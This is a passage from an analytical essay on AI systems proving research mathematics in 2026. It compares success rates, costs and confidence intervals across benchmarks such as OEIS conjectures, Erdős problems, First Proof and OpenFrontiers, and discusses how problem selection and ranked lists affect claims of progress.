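Adamczewski, of the research organization Epoch AI, later ran several newer models on the same 492 conjectures. His harness was much simpler than DeepMind's, giving each model a command line, a text editor, Lean, some algebra software and up to $50 to spend on each conjecture. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 solved 30% of them (147), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 26% and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 22%. When he raised the limit to $200 on a random subset of 100, the best model, Claude Fable 5, solved 44.

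The figure of 147 depends slightly on which software checks the proofs. A second checker rejected solutions to five conjectures with defective formal statements and accepted two proofs that had been too large for the first checker, which brings the total to 144.

Claude Opus 4.8 spent an average of $10 on each conjecture it solved, but this does not include the money it spent on the other 345. Failed runs usually ended because they reached the $50 limit. If they all did, the total cost was

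$$147\times\$10+345\times\$50=\$18{,}720,$$

or about $127 for each solution.

DeepMind's cost figures have the same limitation. *A Taste of the Bitter Lesson in Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) compares the system h1 with AlphaProof Nexus on six Erdős problems and follows DeepMind in reporting costs only for successful attempts. On Erdős problem 125, all of h1's attempts ran into Lean's time limits, so its cost for that problem is undefined. This kind of comparison leaves out problems that a system fails to prove, however much it spends on them.

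### How precise the rates are

An agent that succeeds in 9 of 353 attempts could have an underlying success rate somewhat above or below 2.5%, because luck affects the count. A 95% interval gives the range of underlying rates reasonably consistent with that count.

If the underlying rate is r and the agent tries n problems, it solves nr of them on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{nr(1-r)}$. Wilson's method, a standard way of calculating such an interval, includes every r for which the actual count is within 1.96 standard deviations of nr. Solving for r, with $\hat p$ as the observed rate and z = 1.96, gives

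$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

For DeepMind's Erdős problems, $\hat p$ = 9/353 = 0.0255 and $z^2/n$ = 3.84/353 = 0.0109. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. The middle of the numerator is 0.0255 + 0.0054 = 0.0309.
2. The two terms under the root are 0.0000704 and 0.0000077. Their sum has a square root of 0.00884, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.0173.
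3. The lower end is (0.0309 − 0.0173)/1.0109 = 0.013, and the upper end is (0.0309 + 0.0173)/1.0109 = 0.048.

The interval therefore runs from about 1.3% to 4.8%. As a check, an agent with an underlying rate of 1.3% would solve about five of the 353 problems on average, and one with a rate of 4.8% would solve about 17. Solving nine would be unusual but not implausible for either agent.

The table applies the same formula to the other releases.

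| System and problems | Solved | Rate | 95% interval | What counts as solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aletheia, Erdős problems | 13 of 700 | 1.9% | 1.1–3.2% | A correct answer, new or from the literature |
| AlphaProof Nexus, Erdős problems | 9 of 353 | 2.5% | 1.3–4.8% | A Lean proof or disproof |
| AlphaProof Nexus, OEIS | 44 of 492 | 8.9% | 6.7–11.8% | A Lean proof or disproof |
| Claude Opus 4.8, same OEIS list, $50 each | 147 of 492 | 29.9% | 26.0–34.1% | A Lean proof or disproof |
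| Claude Fable 5, 100 of the OEIS list, $200 each | 44 of 100 | 44% | 34.7–53.8% | A Lean proof or disproof |
| OpenAI, August, according to the rumour | 10 of about 500 | 2% | 1.1–3.6% | A published result |
| OpenAI, October, full solutions | about 234 of 4,000 | 5.9% | 5.2–6.6% | A manuscript, with or without Lean |
| OpenAI, October, any progress | 372 of about 4,000 | 9.3% | 8.4–10.2% | A manuscript, with or without Lean |

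The intervals for October are narrow because the sample of 4,000 is large, but they account only for random variation. Counting partial results changes the rate by 3.4 percentage points, more than the width of either interval. The formula also assumes that success on one problem is independent of success on the others, but a single sign error invalidated three of OpenAI's manuscripts.

### The earlier figure of 45%

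Leech and colleagues call the October results "insanely impressive" but point out that the rate is lower than the 45% from an earlier OpenAI announcement. They cite a social media post by Elliot Glazer for that figure. They do not explain which problems the 45% covered, how many there were or what counted as a solution.

Without that information, the 45% cannot go in the table. If it meant 9 problems out of 20, the interval would run from 26% to 66%, and if it meant 450 out of 1,000, from 42% to 48%. The figure also doesn't show that the October model was worse than its predecessor or that OpenAI had exaggerated, because the same model could easily score 45% on one list of problems and 9% on another. Claude Fable 5 solved 44% of a sample of little-studied OEIS conjectures, so a rate like this is quite possible on a suitable list.

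### Why the rates do not form a trend

The apparent trend in the success rates depends on which DeepMind result comes first. DeepMind's 2.5% in May, the rumoured 2% in August and OpenAI's 5.9% in October seem to show that AI's capability stalled over the summer and then almost tripled. If we start with DeepMind's OEIS result instead, the sequence is 8.9%, 2% and 5.9%, and AI appears to have got worse.

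The choice of problems alone can produce differences of this size. AlphaProof Nexus's success rate was 3.5 times as high on the OEIS conjectures as on the Erdős problems, and the two intervals do not overlap. Newer models may not score higher if the problems are also harder. Adamczewski and Bloom tested models on 68 Erdős problems chosen for being interesting and difficult. The success rate was 3% at $300 per attempt, and only the newest model solved any.

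On the OEIS conjectures, each tenfold increase in spending raised the share solved by around ten percentage points. At that rate, increasing the budget from $50 to $200 should account for about six of the 14 points between Claude Opus 4.8's 30% and Claude Fable 5's 44%. The other eight or so could come from the newer model, or partly from chance, since Fable 5 was tested on only 100 conjectures.

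The definition of "solved" has a similar effect. DeepMind accepted only Lean proofs. If 42% to 60% of OpenAI's full solutions had Lean proofs, about the same share as in the whole release, the October rate by DeepMind's standard would be only 2.5% to 3.5%. OpenAI's model may still have been better than AlphaProof Nexus, because OpenAI may have chosen much harder problems.

A comparison over time is fairer when the list of problems stays the same, as it did for the 492 OEIS conjectures. The success rate on these rose from 9% to 30%, which is far too large an increase to be luck. The successful runs cost about the same on average, around $10 each, and the newer models could not have memorized DeepMind's solutions because their training data ended before DeepMind published them.

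Both the model and the harness changed between the two runs, so either could explain the improvement. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out in February 2026 and Claude Opus 4.8 in May. Adamczewski thinks a simple harness may work better than an elaborate one because it lets the model choose how to use its tools. On the subset of 100, however, a more complex harness made no difference, and neither did access to 476,000 mathematics papers. This suggests the newer models account for most of the improvement, although DeepMind's evolutionary search was a different design from anything he tested. The next generation of models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, did only a few percentage points better than the one before, so progress was not steady even on this one list.

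## Tests on problems chosen in advance

The 492 OEIS conjectures allowed a fair comparison between models because every model attempted the same list. Tests like this also address most of the complaints that Terence Tao made about announced successes in his lecture to the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians. Besides the missing failures, Adamczewski and Bloom list three of his complaints: companies often leave out the cost, outsiders can't tell how much people helped, and part of the solution may already have been in the literature. They add that different models rarely attempt the same problems. A test with a fixed list, budget and harness addresses all of these complaints except the one about the literature.

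Fixing the list of problems in advance stops anyone from dropping the failures afterwards, but the score still depends on which problems are chosen. Scores will be high if the list consists of little-studied conjectures and low if it excludes every problem that current models can solve. The score is a success rate for that list, and how well it carries over to other problems depends on who chose the listed problems and how hard they are.

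### First Proof

First Proof is a project led by the mathematicians Mohammed Abouzaid, Nikhil Srivastava, Rachel Ward and Lauren Williams. Its problems come from current research. The contributors have proved the answers but have not published them or put them online, so a model can't look them up.

The first batch of ten problems, in February 2026, was an informal experiment. The organizers posted the problems, let anyone work on them for a week, and then released the solutions. Participants together solved at least six, according to Harvard FAS's *Inquiry & Impact*, but nobody formally graded the answers or verified that the systems had worked alone. In *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, Tamara Kolda, one of the organizers, contrasts OpenAI's "limited human supervision" with the rule against human mathematical input.

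For the second batch the organizers ran the systems themselves. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, describe the procedure:

1. Mathematicians submitted problems that needed a non-standard idea and had a proof of at most eight pages. A specialist checked each human proof.
2. In late April the contributors tried the problems on several models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with a limit of 30 minutes. The models' providers kept no data from these tests. The organizers dropped two candidates whose answers followed quickly from published work. The models solved none of the ten that remained.
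3. Each system received all ten problems at once, on a machine the organizers controlled, and had 24 hours to answer without human help. It could use only publicly available models.
4. Thirty specialists graded the anonymous answers as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or rejected. At least two of them read each answer.

An answer graded "minor revisions" could contain a mathematical error, but only if the referee would trust another specialist to fix it and would not need to check the correction. A correct answer received at least this grade, even if it was badly written or lacked citations. Nature called the test the first to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

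| System in the second batch | Correct up to minor revisions | 95% interval | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 6 of 10 | 31–83% | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | 5 of 10 | 24–76% | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, one prompt per problem | 5 of 10 | 24–76% | $117 |
| Momus, from Princeton | 1 of 10 | 2–40% | $1,014 |

ProofCouncil, the author-and-critic system described earlier, returned no answer to problem 6 because of errors in OpenAI's interface. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, the model it mainly relies on, solved that problem, so the organizers think ProofCouncil plausibly would have too. This is probably why Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* credits the best system with "six or seven" problems. Technical faults also damaged parts of the Momus run.

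The intervals, from the same formula as before, are very wide. ProofCouncil's result is about as consistent with a true solve rate of one-third on such problems as with one of four-fifths. ProofCouncil cost 27 times as much as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and the only evidence that the extra money helped is that it solved two problems, numbers 3 and 5, that ChatGPT did not. The four systems together solved seven of the ten problems, but as *From Solvers to Research* points out, that is not a 70% score for any one of them.

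### How hard the problems were

The selection rules lower the scores in some ways and raise them in others. Problems that several strong models have just failed are harder for AI than a random sample of research questions. But someone had already found a proof of at most eight pages for every problem, while an open problem may have no proof that short. Some of the problem statements also revealed the answer by asking for a proof of it.

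The time people needed to solve a problem was a poor guide to whether the systems could solve it. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy put four or five months of serious effort into the work behind problem 6, but ChatGPT 5.5 Pro produced an essentially flawless proof for $11. Larry Guth solved problem 4 in about two weeks, using a third of his working time, but no system made substantial progress on it. ChatGPT's attempt cited a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove, and attributed it to a paper by Guth that does not contain it.

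Similarity to published work was a better guide to which problems the systems would solve. Three systems solved problem 2, about a variant of paper Möbius bands, by adapting Richard Schwartz's published proof of a related conjecture. Schwartz had expected this to be the easy route, and thought that somebody who didn't know his proof might need years. ProofCouncil even reused the labels in his paper without citing it. But ProofCouncil also solved problem 5, on a randomly disturbed heat equation, using a different approach from the human one, and its approach impressed the referees.

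Problem 3 shows what a "correct" answer could be. Take some coins that each land heads with probability p, and give them weights that add up to 1. For which p is the total weight of the heads always at least p with probability at least p, whatever the weights? It fails for p = 0.4. With three coins of weight 1/3, at least two must land heads, and the chance of that is

$$3(0.4)^2(0.6)+(0.4)^3=0.352,$$

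which is below 0.4.

The contributors, Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, could prove that the inequality holds for p up to $10^{-46}$, using partial results on a conjecture almost 40 years old. They suspect that proving it for every p up to 1/3 would be about as hard as proving the whole conjecture. ProofCouncil's answer did not make this connection, but it showed that the inequality fails for every p above 1/3 except 1/2 and 1, and proved it for p = 1/k and for p = 2/k, a family that appears to be new. The referees accepted this answer with minor revisions, and it counts as one of ProofCouncil's six successes, although it is only partial and nobody has a full answer. ChatGPT's answer offered a proof for every p up to 1/3, but the referees rejected it because the proof relied on two lemmas that are not in the sources it cited.

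### The third batch

First Proof (2026) announced the results of a third batch of problems on 14 October. The problems had proofs of up to 12 pages, and wrong answers now lost points, which gave systems a reason to leave a problem blank. ProofCouncil, using GPT-6 Astra and other newer models, answered nine of the ten correctly for $1,888. GPT-6 Astra on its own answered seven correctly for $36. Each problem was solved by at least one system.

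Humanize, a harness built on the Chinese model Kimi K3, solved none of the problems and cost about $2,000. Kimi K3 is open-weight, so anyone can download and run it. Every answer from Humanize contained major errors, and the reviewers found it generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025.

First Proof describes the scores of nine and seven as two more than in the previous batch. Its previous count for ProofCouncil apparently includes the problem lost to the interface errors, since the official verdicts for that batch gave ProofCouncil six. The new interval for ProofCouncil is 60% to 98%, which overlaps the old one. A system with a constant 75% success rate would score exactly six about one time in seven and exactly nine about one time in five. *From Solvers to Research* advises against pooling the two batches because the problems and the scoring changed.

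Comparisons within a batch are safer because every system faces the same problems. A gap of nine to none is far too large to be luck, although Humanize and ProofCouncil differ in both harness and model. The fall in cost is also hard to dismiss, since a single model answered seven research problems for $36 four months after the best harness answered six for over $3,000.

Citations and writing improved less. Reviewers judged the citations adequate in four of GPT-6 Astra's ten answers and seven of ProofCouncil's. A third of ProofCouncil's answers had a negative average score for exposition.

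First Proof's results depend on who judges the proofs. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that its harness, Ansatz, passed all ten problems of the second batch. A model, rather than a panel of specialists, accepted nine of the proofs, and the tenth pass was for a partial answer to the coin problem. Jiang and colleagues distinguish these results from expert validation. The paper also appeared four months after First Proof published the human solutions. A list like First Proof's is a clean test only once, so the organizers keep writing new batches.

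### Questions that nobody had answered

ProofCouncil's developers also tried it on 30 questions from mathematicians, mostly at ETH Zurich, who did not have the answers. Schmitt and colleagues had received reviews of 21 outputs when they published:

| Verdict | Outputs |
|---|---|
| Complete solution | 5 |
| Possibly complete, awaiting verification | 2 |
| Useful partial progress | 8 |
| No errors, but little progress | 4 |
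| Solved an easier problem than intended | 2 |

ProofCouncil solved five of the 21 reviewed problems, or 24%, with an interval of 11% to 45%. Of the nine problems without a review, six were still waiting for feedback, and ProofCouncil produced no output for the other three because of execution errors. If none of the two doubtful and six unreviewed outputs is correct, ProofCouncil solved 5 of all 30 problems, or 17%. If all eight are correct, it solved 13, or 43%.

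These rates are mostly below the 60% from First Proof, as one would expect when nobody knows whether a short proof exists. The evidence for a real difference is modest, because the samples are small and the questions came from different people. The developers also changed prompts and fixed bugs between runs, partly in response to the reviews, so the runs did not test one finished system.

No reviewer found a false proof among the outputs that claimed to solve the stated problem. This is useful because it saves mathematicians from reading wrong answers. They had rejected more than two-thirds of the Aletheia answers they could judge, after having to read all of them.

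### Epoch AI's lists

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems* is a collection of unsolved questions whose answers a computer can check. Epoch grades each problem's importance before it is solved, so nobody can adjust the grade to suit the result. The first problem to be solved, in 2026, was a Ramsey-style question by Will Brian and Paul Larson. Ramsey theory studies how large a structure can grow before some pattern becomes unavoidable. Because a computer must be able to check the answers, the collection favours problems that ask for a mathematical object over those that ask for a theory, whatever their importance.

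FrontierMath Erdős, the list of 68 problems mentioned earlier, also covers general statements, because it accepts any Lean proof or disproof. Bloom picked the problems from 652 open problems on his website. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them, a success rate of 3%, with an interval of about 1% to 10%.

Adamczewski and Bloom then gave a pre-release version of Astra more attempts, often with more money, and its total rose to five. They do not count these runs as a benchmark score, but they help show how success is distributed across problems. Astra proved problem 126 in all four attempts, for $154 to $249 each. It proved problem 548 in one attempt out of three, which took 20 hours and cost $363, and problem 571 in one attempt out of three, which took 41 hours and cost $617. None of the 172 completed attempts on 56 other problems succeeded.

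If every problem had the same 3% chance per attempt, four successes out of four on a given problem would be about a one-in-a-million event. The chances evidently differ a great deal between problems, so repeating the attempts helps less than it would if they were all equal. A larger budget still helps with some problems. The successful proofs of 548 and 571 each cost more than the $300 that the official test allowed.

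### OpenFrontiers-Bench

Researchers can also test agents on recently solved problems to see whether they find a solution independently. *OpenFrontiers* (Yao, Wang and Zhang, 2026) collected 12,151 research problems and built a benchmark of 200 mathematics problems, each with a statement in Lean. People or AI systems had solved 110 of the 200 during 2026, and the other 90 were still open. An AI system had supplied the key mathematics for 55 of the 110.

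The researchers ran seven agents on a subset of 50 problems, 40 solved and 10 open. Each agent had one attempt of three hours at each problem under each of three conditions:

- Closed book: the agent could run code and test proofs in Lean, but could not search for anything.
- Frozen retrieval: it could also search papers and websites as they stood before 6 January 2026, a week before the earliest of the solutions.
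- Live web: it could search the current internet, including the published solutions.

An answer counted only if two independent checkers accepted the Lean proof. Many agents stopped after a few minutes, so the researchers also ran a version in which the software repeatedly displayed the time remaining. The table shows that version's results on the 40 solved problems.

| Agent's model | Closed book | Frozen retrieval | Live web |
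|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 7 | 5 | 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4 | 3 | 24 |
| Kimi K3 | 3 | 2 | 15 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3 | 3 | 15 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 2 | 0 | 16 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 2 | 13 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The live-web scores mostly measure how well the agents search. In 167 of the 181 successes across both versions of the test, the agent had fetched a page with a known solution. For example, no agent solved Erdős problem 152 in 28 attempts without the live web, but 11 of 14 attempts with it succeeded. In all 11, the agent had first opened the problem's web page or discussion thread, which linked to a Lean proof.

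In the two conditions without the published solutions, the agents rarely succeeded, and 44 of their 53 successes were on the same three problems, all of which people had solved with short constructions. They solved only one of the 21 problems with the highest importance rating, and only once. They solved no open problem on their own. Access to the older literature did not help, so the agents probably did not fail for lack of background reading.

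Some of the closed-book successes may also depend partly on earlier solutions. A model can learn from its predecessors' output, so Yao and colleagues calculated a second score that excludes problems solved by the same company's models or before the model's training data ended. GPT-6.1 Sol's second score is 4 out of 15.

### Why rediscovery was rare while famous problems fell

These scores come from the same months as the proof of the Navier–Stokes result and OpenAI's October release. Several differences between the tests help explain the contrast.

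Anthropic's agent ran on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's ran on GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, rather than on the companies' strongest models, Claude Fable and GPT-6 Astra. Results from First Proof's third batch suggest that the choice of model matters a great deal. Kimi K3 is the only model that was clearly in both tests, and it did badly in both.

The budgets were also small. OpenFrontiers allowed one agent three hours, compared with 88 hours for a group that grew to about 10,000 agents. Astra's successful attempt at Erdős problem 571 took almost 14 times as long as OpenFrontiers allowed. Unless prompted to continue, the Claude and GPT agents typically gave up within about four minutes. Prompting raised GPT-6.1 Sol's closed-book score from two to seven and Claude Sonnet 5.5's from zero to four, although most of Sonnet's attempts stalled, with the agent repeating that it could make no progress.

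OpenFrontiers also required a formal proof, so agents had to find an argument and write it in Lean within the same three hours. After OpenAI's agents found their Navier–Stokes proof, GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours to formalize and verify it. First Proof's referees accepted proofs in ordinary language, even with small errors, and more than half of the manuscripts in OpenAI's October release had no complete Lean proof. On OpenFrontiers, an agent with the right idea but an incomplete formalization scores zero. The results do not show how often this happened, so we can't tell how many failures were due to weak mathematics and how many to slow formalization.

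Finally, a model with a low success rate can still solve many problems. In October, OpenAI's unreleased model fully solved 5.9% of 4,000 problems, which is about 234, and the failures attract much less attention than the solutions. GPT-6.1 Sol had a higher success rate, 17.5%, because it solved seven out of 40. This does not make it the better model, because somebody had already solved all 40 of its problems, and many of OpenAI's 4,000 may be beyond anyone at present.

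## Progress on long-standing and ranked lists of problems

The benchmarks in the last section are new, and most of their creators chose the problems with AI in mind. Mathematicians have kept lists of important open problems for more than a century, and those who wrote the older lists could not have picked problems to suit a language model. We also know roughly how fast people solved those problems before 2026, so we can ask whether the pace has changed.

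### METR's search for a change of pace

For *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026), METR's AI agents collected dated records of many kinds of discovery, and METR looked for a change in slope around January 2026. It counted discoveries whether or not anyone credited AI with them, which avoids arguments about how much AI contributed to each one. METR warns that the data probably still contain mistakes.

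Five of the records follow fixed lists of mathematics problems.

| List | Solved by August 2026 | Solved with AI |
|---|---|---|
| David Hilbert's problems (1900), split into 28 rows | 12 | None |
| Stephen Smale's 18 problems (1998) | 5 | The Jacobian conjecture |
| The 7 Millennium Prize Problems (2000) | 1 | None |
| The Open Problems Project, 78 problems in computational geometry | 17 | None |
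| Ben Green's open problems (since 2018), 101 rows | 13 by the end of 2025, then two and a half more | One and a half |

Most of these lists are too short, or their solutions too rare, to show a change of pace. Green's list is the most useful, because people solved 13 of its problems between 2019 and 2025, steadily, at just under two a year. At that rate, we would expect about 1.2 solutions between January and mid-August 2026. In that period, Liam Price, a former mathematics student, answered one problem with GPT-5.4 Pro, OpenAI's Astra answered half of another by constructing a non-sofic group, and the mathematicians Ma, Tang and Xu solved a third problem.

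If solutions arrive at random at a constant average rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. The chance of at least three when we expect 1.2 is

$$1-e^{-1.2}\left(1+1.2+\frac{1.2^2}{2}\right)\approx 12\%.$$

Even if the half-solved problem is counted as solved, the result could easily be luck. METR called the evidence from these lists weak.

Progress on the Open Problems Project slowed after 2010. People solved 13 of the 17 problems by 2010 and the other four in 2015, 2019, 2023 and 2024. Progress on a fixed list tends to slow because people solve the easier problems first.

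The Erdős list contains far more problems, but their solutions are hard to date. METR's survey dated each solution by the year of the paper cited for it on Thomas Bloom's website, although Bloom warns against doing so. The resulting series rises in 2024, for reasons METR could not explain, and again in 2026, with a burst of solutions credited to AI.

METR concluded that progress in mathematics had probably accelerated, but that this was hard to measure. The preprint server arXiv received 377 combinatorics papers in January 2026 and 743 in July, though more papers do not necessarily mean more discoveries.

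A count of discoveries can be misleading, as in computer security. In the first half of 2026, newly recorded software vulnerabilities rose 45% on the previous six months, but the number that attackers were known to have exploited rose only 10%. Attackers often take months to exploit a flaw, which may explain some of the gap. Still, a count of solved mathematics problems could similarly overstate progress if most of the new solutions were to minor problems.

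### No acceleration in optimization

METR found no clear acceleration in optimization, the work of making a program or method faster or more efficient. It followed seven records, including the strength of the chess program Stockfish, the speed of the commercial solver Gurobi and the time needed to train a small language model.

AI had contributed to some of these. The company Hiverge used it to cut the record time for training an image classifier by about 23%, but earlier human improvements had been about as large. Stockfish had gained about 50 points a year on the Elo scale of chess strength since 2013, none of them from a change credited to AI. The best proven exponent for matrix multiplication, which describes how the number of operations grows with the size of the matrices, fell only from 2.3737 to 2.371339 after 2010, in six steps all made by people.

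METR was surprised by this, because researchers had reported in January that a simple AI system improved on the best known result for all five optimization problems they tried. METR suggested that people may spend more computing power on some fields than on others, that some fields may be harder for language models, and that companies may keep discoveries secret. Secrecy could explain a lot about methods for training AI, which companies have good reason to hide from competitors, but it's a less convincing explanation for chess programs and matrix multiplication.

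### What happened after August

Several of the mathematical series soon went out of date. METR had called the Millennium problems "too sparse" to be informative, with one solution in 26 years. Two more solutions followed within eleven weeks, to Navier–Stokes in September and the Riemann hypothesis in November. Both problems are also on Smale's list, so METR's count for that list rises from five to seven. The Riemann hypothesis is also part of Hilbert's eighth problem.

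The finding on optimization has held up better, although OpenAI's October release included two striking theorems about the speed of algorithms. Aaronson reports that the model found ways to compute the Fourier transform and to multiply whole numbers in fewer than about n log n steps, a barrier that had stood since the 1960s. The new running time is roughly n times log n raised to the power 0.999…, with about a dozen nines. Even if the new methods had no other overhead, they would save less than a billionth of the work for any n that a computer could store. Aaronson doesn't expect anyone to use the new Fourier transform soon. Neither algorithm is in METR's seven series, which mostly measure practical gains.

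### The most-discussed problems

djbinder covered the months that METR had missed, in an analysis published on 2 December. djbinder ranked open problems by how often research papers mention them. People and AI systems resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The earlier record for a single year was four.

The earlier 34 years saw fewer than 32 solutions, or less than one a year. The 32 solutions in six months amount to 64 a year, which is about 70 times the earlier average and 16 times the rate in the best earlier year.

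Ranking problems by mentions could exaggerate this contrast. Papers stop discussing a problem as open once somebody solves it, so a problem solved in 1995 had less time to collect mentions than one that stayed open until 2026. But this could hardly explain the whole difference. Even if the ranking missed nine out of ten earlier solutions, the true earlier pace would be about nine a year, and the recent pace would still be seven times as fast.

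The pace was also uneven. OpenAI released hundreds of results on a single day in October, some of which it had been preparing for weeks, so the figure of 64 a year is based on an unusual half-year. The count is strong evidence that mathematics has sped up, but weaker evidence that agents can do the work alone, because it includes problems that people solved with heavy help from AI.

### A ranking by language models

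Another ranking, ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), is based on language models' judgements of which of two problems is more important. A statistical model combined these judgements into a ranking of 1,273 candidates, and ProofAtlas published the top 500. The judgements took into account how central each problem is to its field, how far a solution would reach into other fields, how famous the problem is and whether it might have scientific or practical uses.

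ProofAtlas gave OpenAI's models and Claude a weight of 1.00, the Chinese model GLM 0.95 and DeepSeek 0.90. It describes these weights as choices rather than measurements, and warns that nearby ranks can be uncertain. It also says the ranking is neither an expert consensus nor a forecast of which problems will be solved next.

According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI's October release contained apparent proofs for 90 of the top 500 problems, or 18% of the list. Assuming each problem was counted only once, about three-quarters of the 372 problems in the release were not on the list, so the release mixed important problems with a larger number of less important ones.

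The 18% and djbinder's 32% are not directly comparable, because the 18% comes from one company's release and a list of 500 problems, while the 32% covers everyone's results over six months on a list of 100.

### Fame and importance

Both rankings partly measure fame. The Collatz conjecture, which is on ProofAtlas's list, is that if you start from any positive whole number and keep halving it when it is even, or tripling it and adding one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Anyone can understand this, and papers often mention it, but few other theorems depend on it, whereas thousands depend on the Riemann hypothesis. Counting mentions doesn't distinguish problems that are famous because they are easy to understand from problems that are famous because many theorems depend on them.

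How often a problem is mentioned also depends on the size of its field. If one field publishes ten times as many papers as another, its central problem will tend to get ten times as many mentions, even if the two problems are equally deep.

ProofAtlas is meant to measure more than fame, but its language models learned which problems matter partly from the same literature that djbinder counted. If the two rankings agree, that is therefore weaker evidence that they are right than agreement between two independent groups of experts would be. The tiers in Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* are based on mathematicians' own opinions, but they cover far fewer problems.

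Specialists' reactions suggest that the models' ranking isn't badly wrong. Proofs and Prompts collected reactions to the October release, including one from Xiaolei Wu, who wrote that the results in group theory were "almost all the major open problems in my field". One was whether Thompson's group F is amenable, meaning whether the group allows a consistent notion of average. Henry Wilton named the Cannon conjecture among more than a dozen problems in the release that he cared a lot about. Both problems are in ProofAtlas's top 500.

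A more direct sign of a result's depth is that other people can use it. Quanta Magazine reports that Bloom and three other mathematicians used techniques related to those in the unit distance disproof to refute a version of another long-standing Erdős conjecture, which is roughly that a set of numbers cannot have both few different sums and few different products. They found sets of real numbers with fewer different sums and products than the conjecture allows, though the version for whole numbers remains open. Neither ranking would count this later work toward the unit distance result.

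### Partial results

Counts of important problems can also be wrong if they include partial answers. The plane-colouring problem, for example, is in ProofAtlas's top 500, but the October paper on it ruled out only one of the three possible answers.

If 63% of the 90 were full solutions, as in the whole release, the model fully solved about 57 of the top 500 problems (11%). The true number could be lower, because solving a special case of a famous problem is often much easier than solving the whole problem.

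ProofAtlas marks 243 of its 500 problems as open with some subcases solved, so nearly half the list would count as "addressed" if solving any special case were enough. The choice of standard also affects how later results are counted. For example, the list includes Cohen and Lenstra's predictions about class groups. Google DeepMind's December paper proves one of them, which is a major theorem but leaves infinitely many others unproven.

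djbinder's 32 is a count of resolved problems, so it should suffer less from this. Even so, the date of a resolution can depend on how one states the problem. For Navier–Stokes, the date is September or November, depending on whether one allows an outside force.

### The objection that AI picks easy problems

Many people have suspected that AI succeeds mostly on problems that experts never seriously tried. In *Mathematics in the Dark Forest*, Anderson (2026) gives a sarcastic recipe for mathematical research with AI: find an open problem, "maybe a not-so-famous one", that some respected mathematician liked enough to publicize, paste it into a chatbot, and add a few words of encouragement.

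Early successes on the Erdős list fit this description fairly well. In December 2025 Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and Liam Price began giving batches of Erdős problems to GPT-5.2. The model did badly when told a problem was unsolved, so they made the problems sound easier than they were. On Christmas morning Barreto announced a solution to problem 333, but a few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had solved it himself in 1977. By 4 January the pair had a solution to problem 728, about when certain numbers are divisible by others, and nobody could find an earlier one.

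Bloom had expected many of the problems to be solvable, and hoped that modern methods would resolve the more obscure ones and leave "a core of interesting, difficult problems". Quanta adds that Erdős problems vary widely in difficulty and importance, and that most are in number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, where language models do relatively well.

The list is also an awkward record of progress because some solutions are recorded late and Bloom keeps adding problems. During 2024 and the first eight months of 2025, the site changed the status of 111 problems from open to solved, or between five and six a month, but some of these had been solved years earlier. Bloom had catalogued nearly 1,000 problems by August 2025, and a year later the site listed 1,217, of which 565 were solved and 652 were open. A fall in the number of open problems therefore understates the number of solutions,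 and the share solved depends partly on which problems Bloom added.

Tao argues that good problems are scarce, as drinking water can be in a country surrounded by ocean. It is easy to produce endless open problems, such as asking for some very distant digit of π, but solving most of them would teach nobody anything. By this standard, solving a million conjectures could matter less than solving ten well-chosen ones.

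Experts' opinions of what AI could do were also modest until recently. Before the unit distance result, Epoch AI's interviewers asked Daniel Litt in *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time* for the hardest problem AI could solve. He said a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad was a good baseline.

The ranked lists are the best answer to this objection. Many papers discuss the problems near the top of djbinder's ranking, so these problems aren't neglected, and any easy solution would probably have turned up long ago. Dana Moshkovitz, for example, had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years without resolving it. The October release also settled whether random choices ever help a computer with very little memory. According to Aaronson, hardly anyone doubted that the answer was no, but a whole community of researchers had been trying to prove it.

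The problems AI has solved are still a biased sample of the important ones, because companies choose what to attempt and a published list makes choosing easy. Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford told Quanta that AI laboratories had realized Bloom's website could serve as a benchmark, and a list of open problems is "a bullseye painted on your field", according to the description of Anderson's essay. AI may therefore progress faster on listed problems than on questions that nobody has written down or in areas where the work consists of building theories.

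The objection that AI solves only easy problems is impossible to refute if "easy" just means that an AI managed to solve the problem. Wu noticed something similar in October, when some people were still saying that the problems solved in their own fields had not been very important. But AI has solved a great many obscure problems and a substantial number of the most important ones, as judged before they were solved.

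### The objection that the proofs reuse known methods

In *AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (August 2026), the computer security expert Bruce Schneier and the mathematician Kasra Rafi acknowledged that the results were stunning but still judged AI models "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians". They divided AI's results into two kinds: counterexamples to statements that people had been trying to prove, and new applications of known techniques.

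Leech and colleagues counted 78 counterexamples among the 372 results in the October release, or 21%. djbinder found that counterexamples were about a fifth of AI's results on the 300 most-discussed problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. The two AI figures are not independent, because both include the October results, but neither supports the idea that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples.

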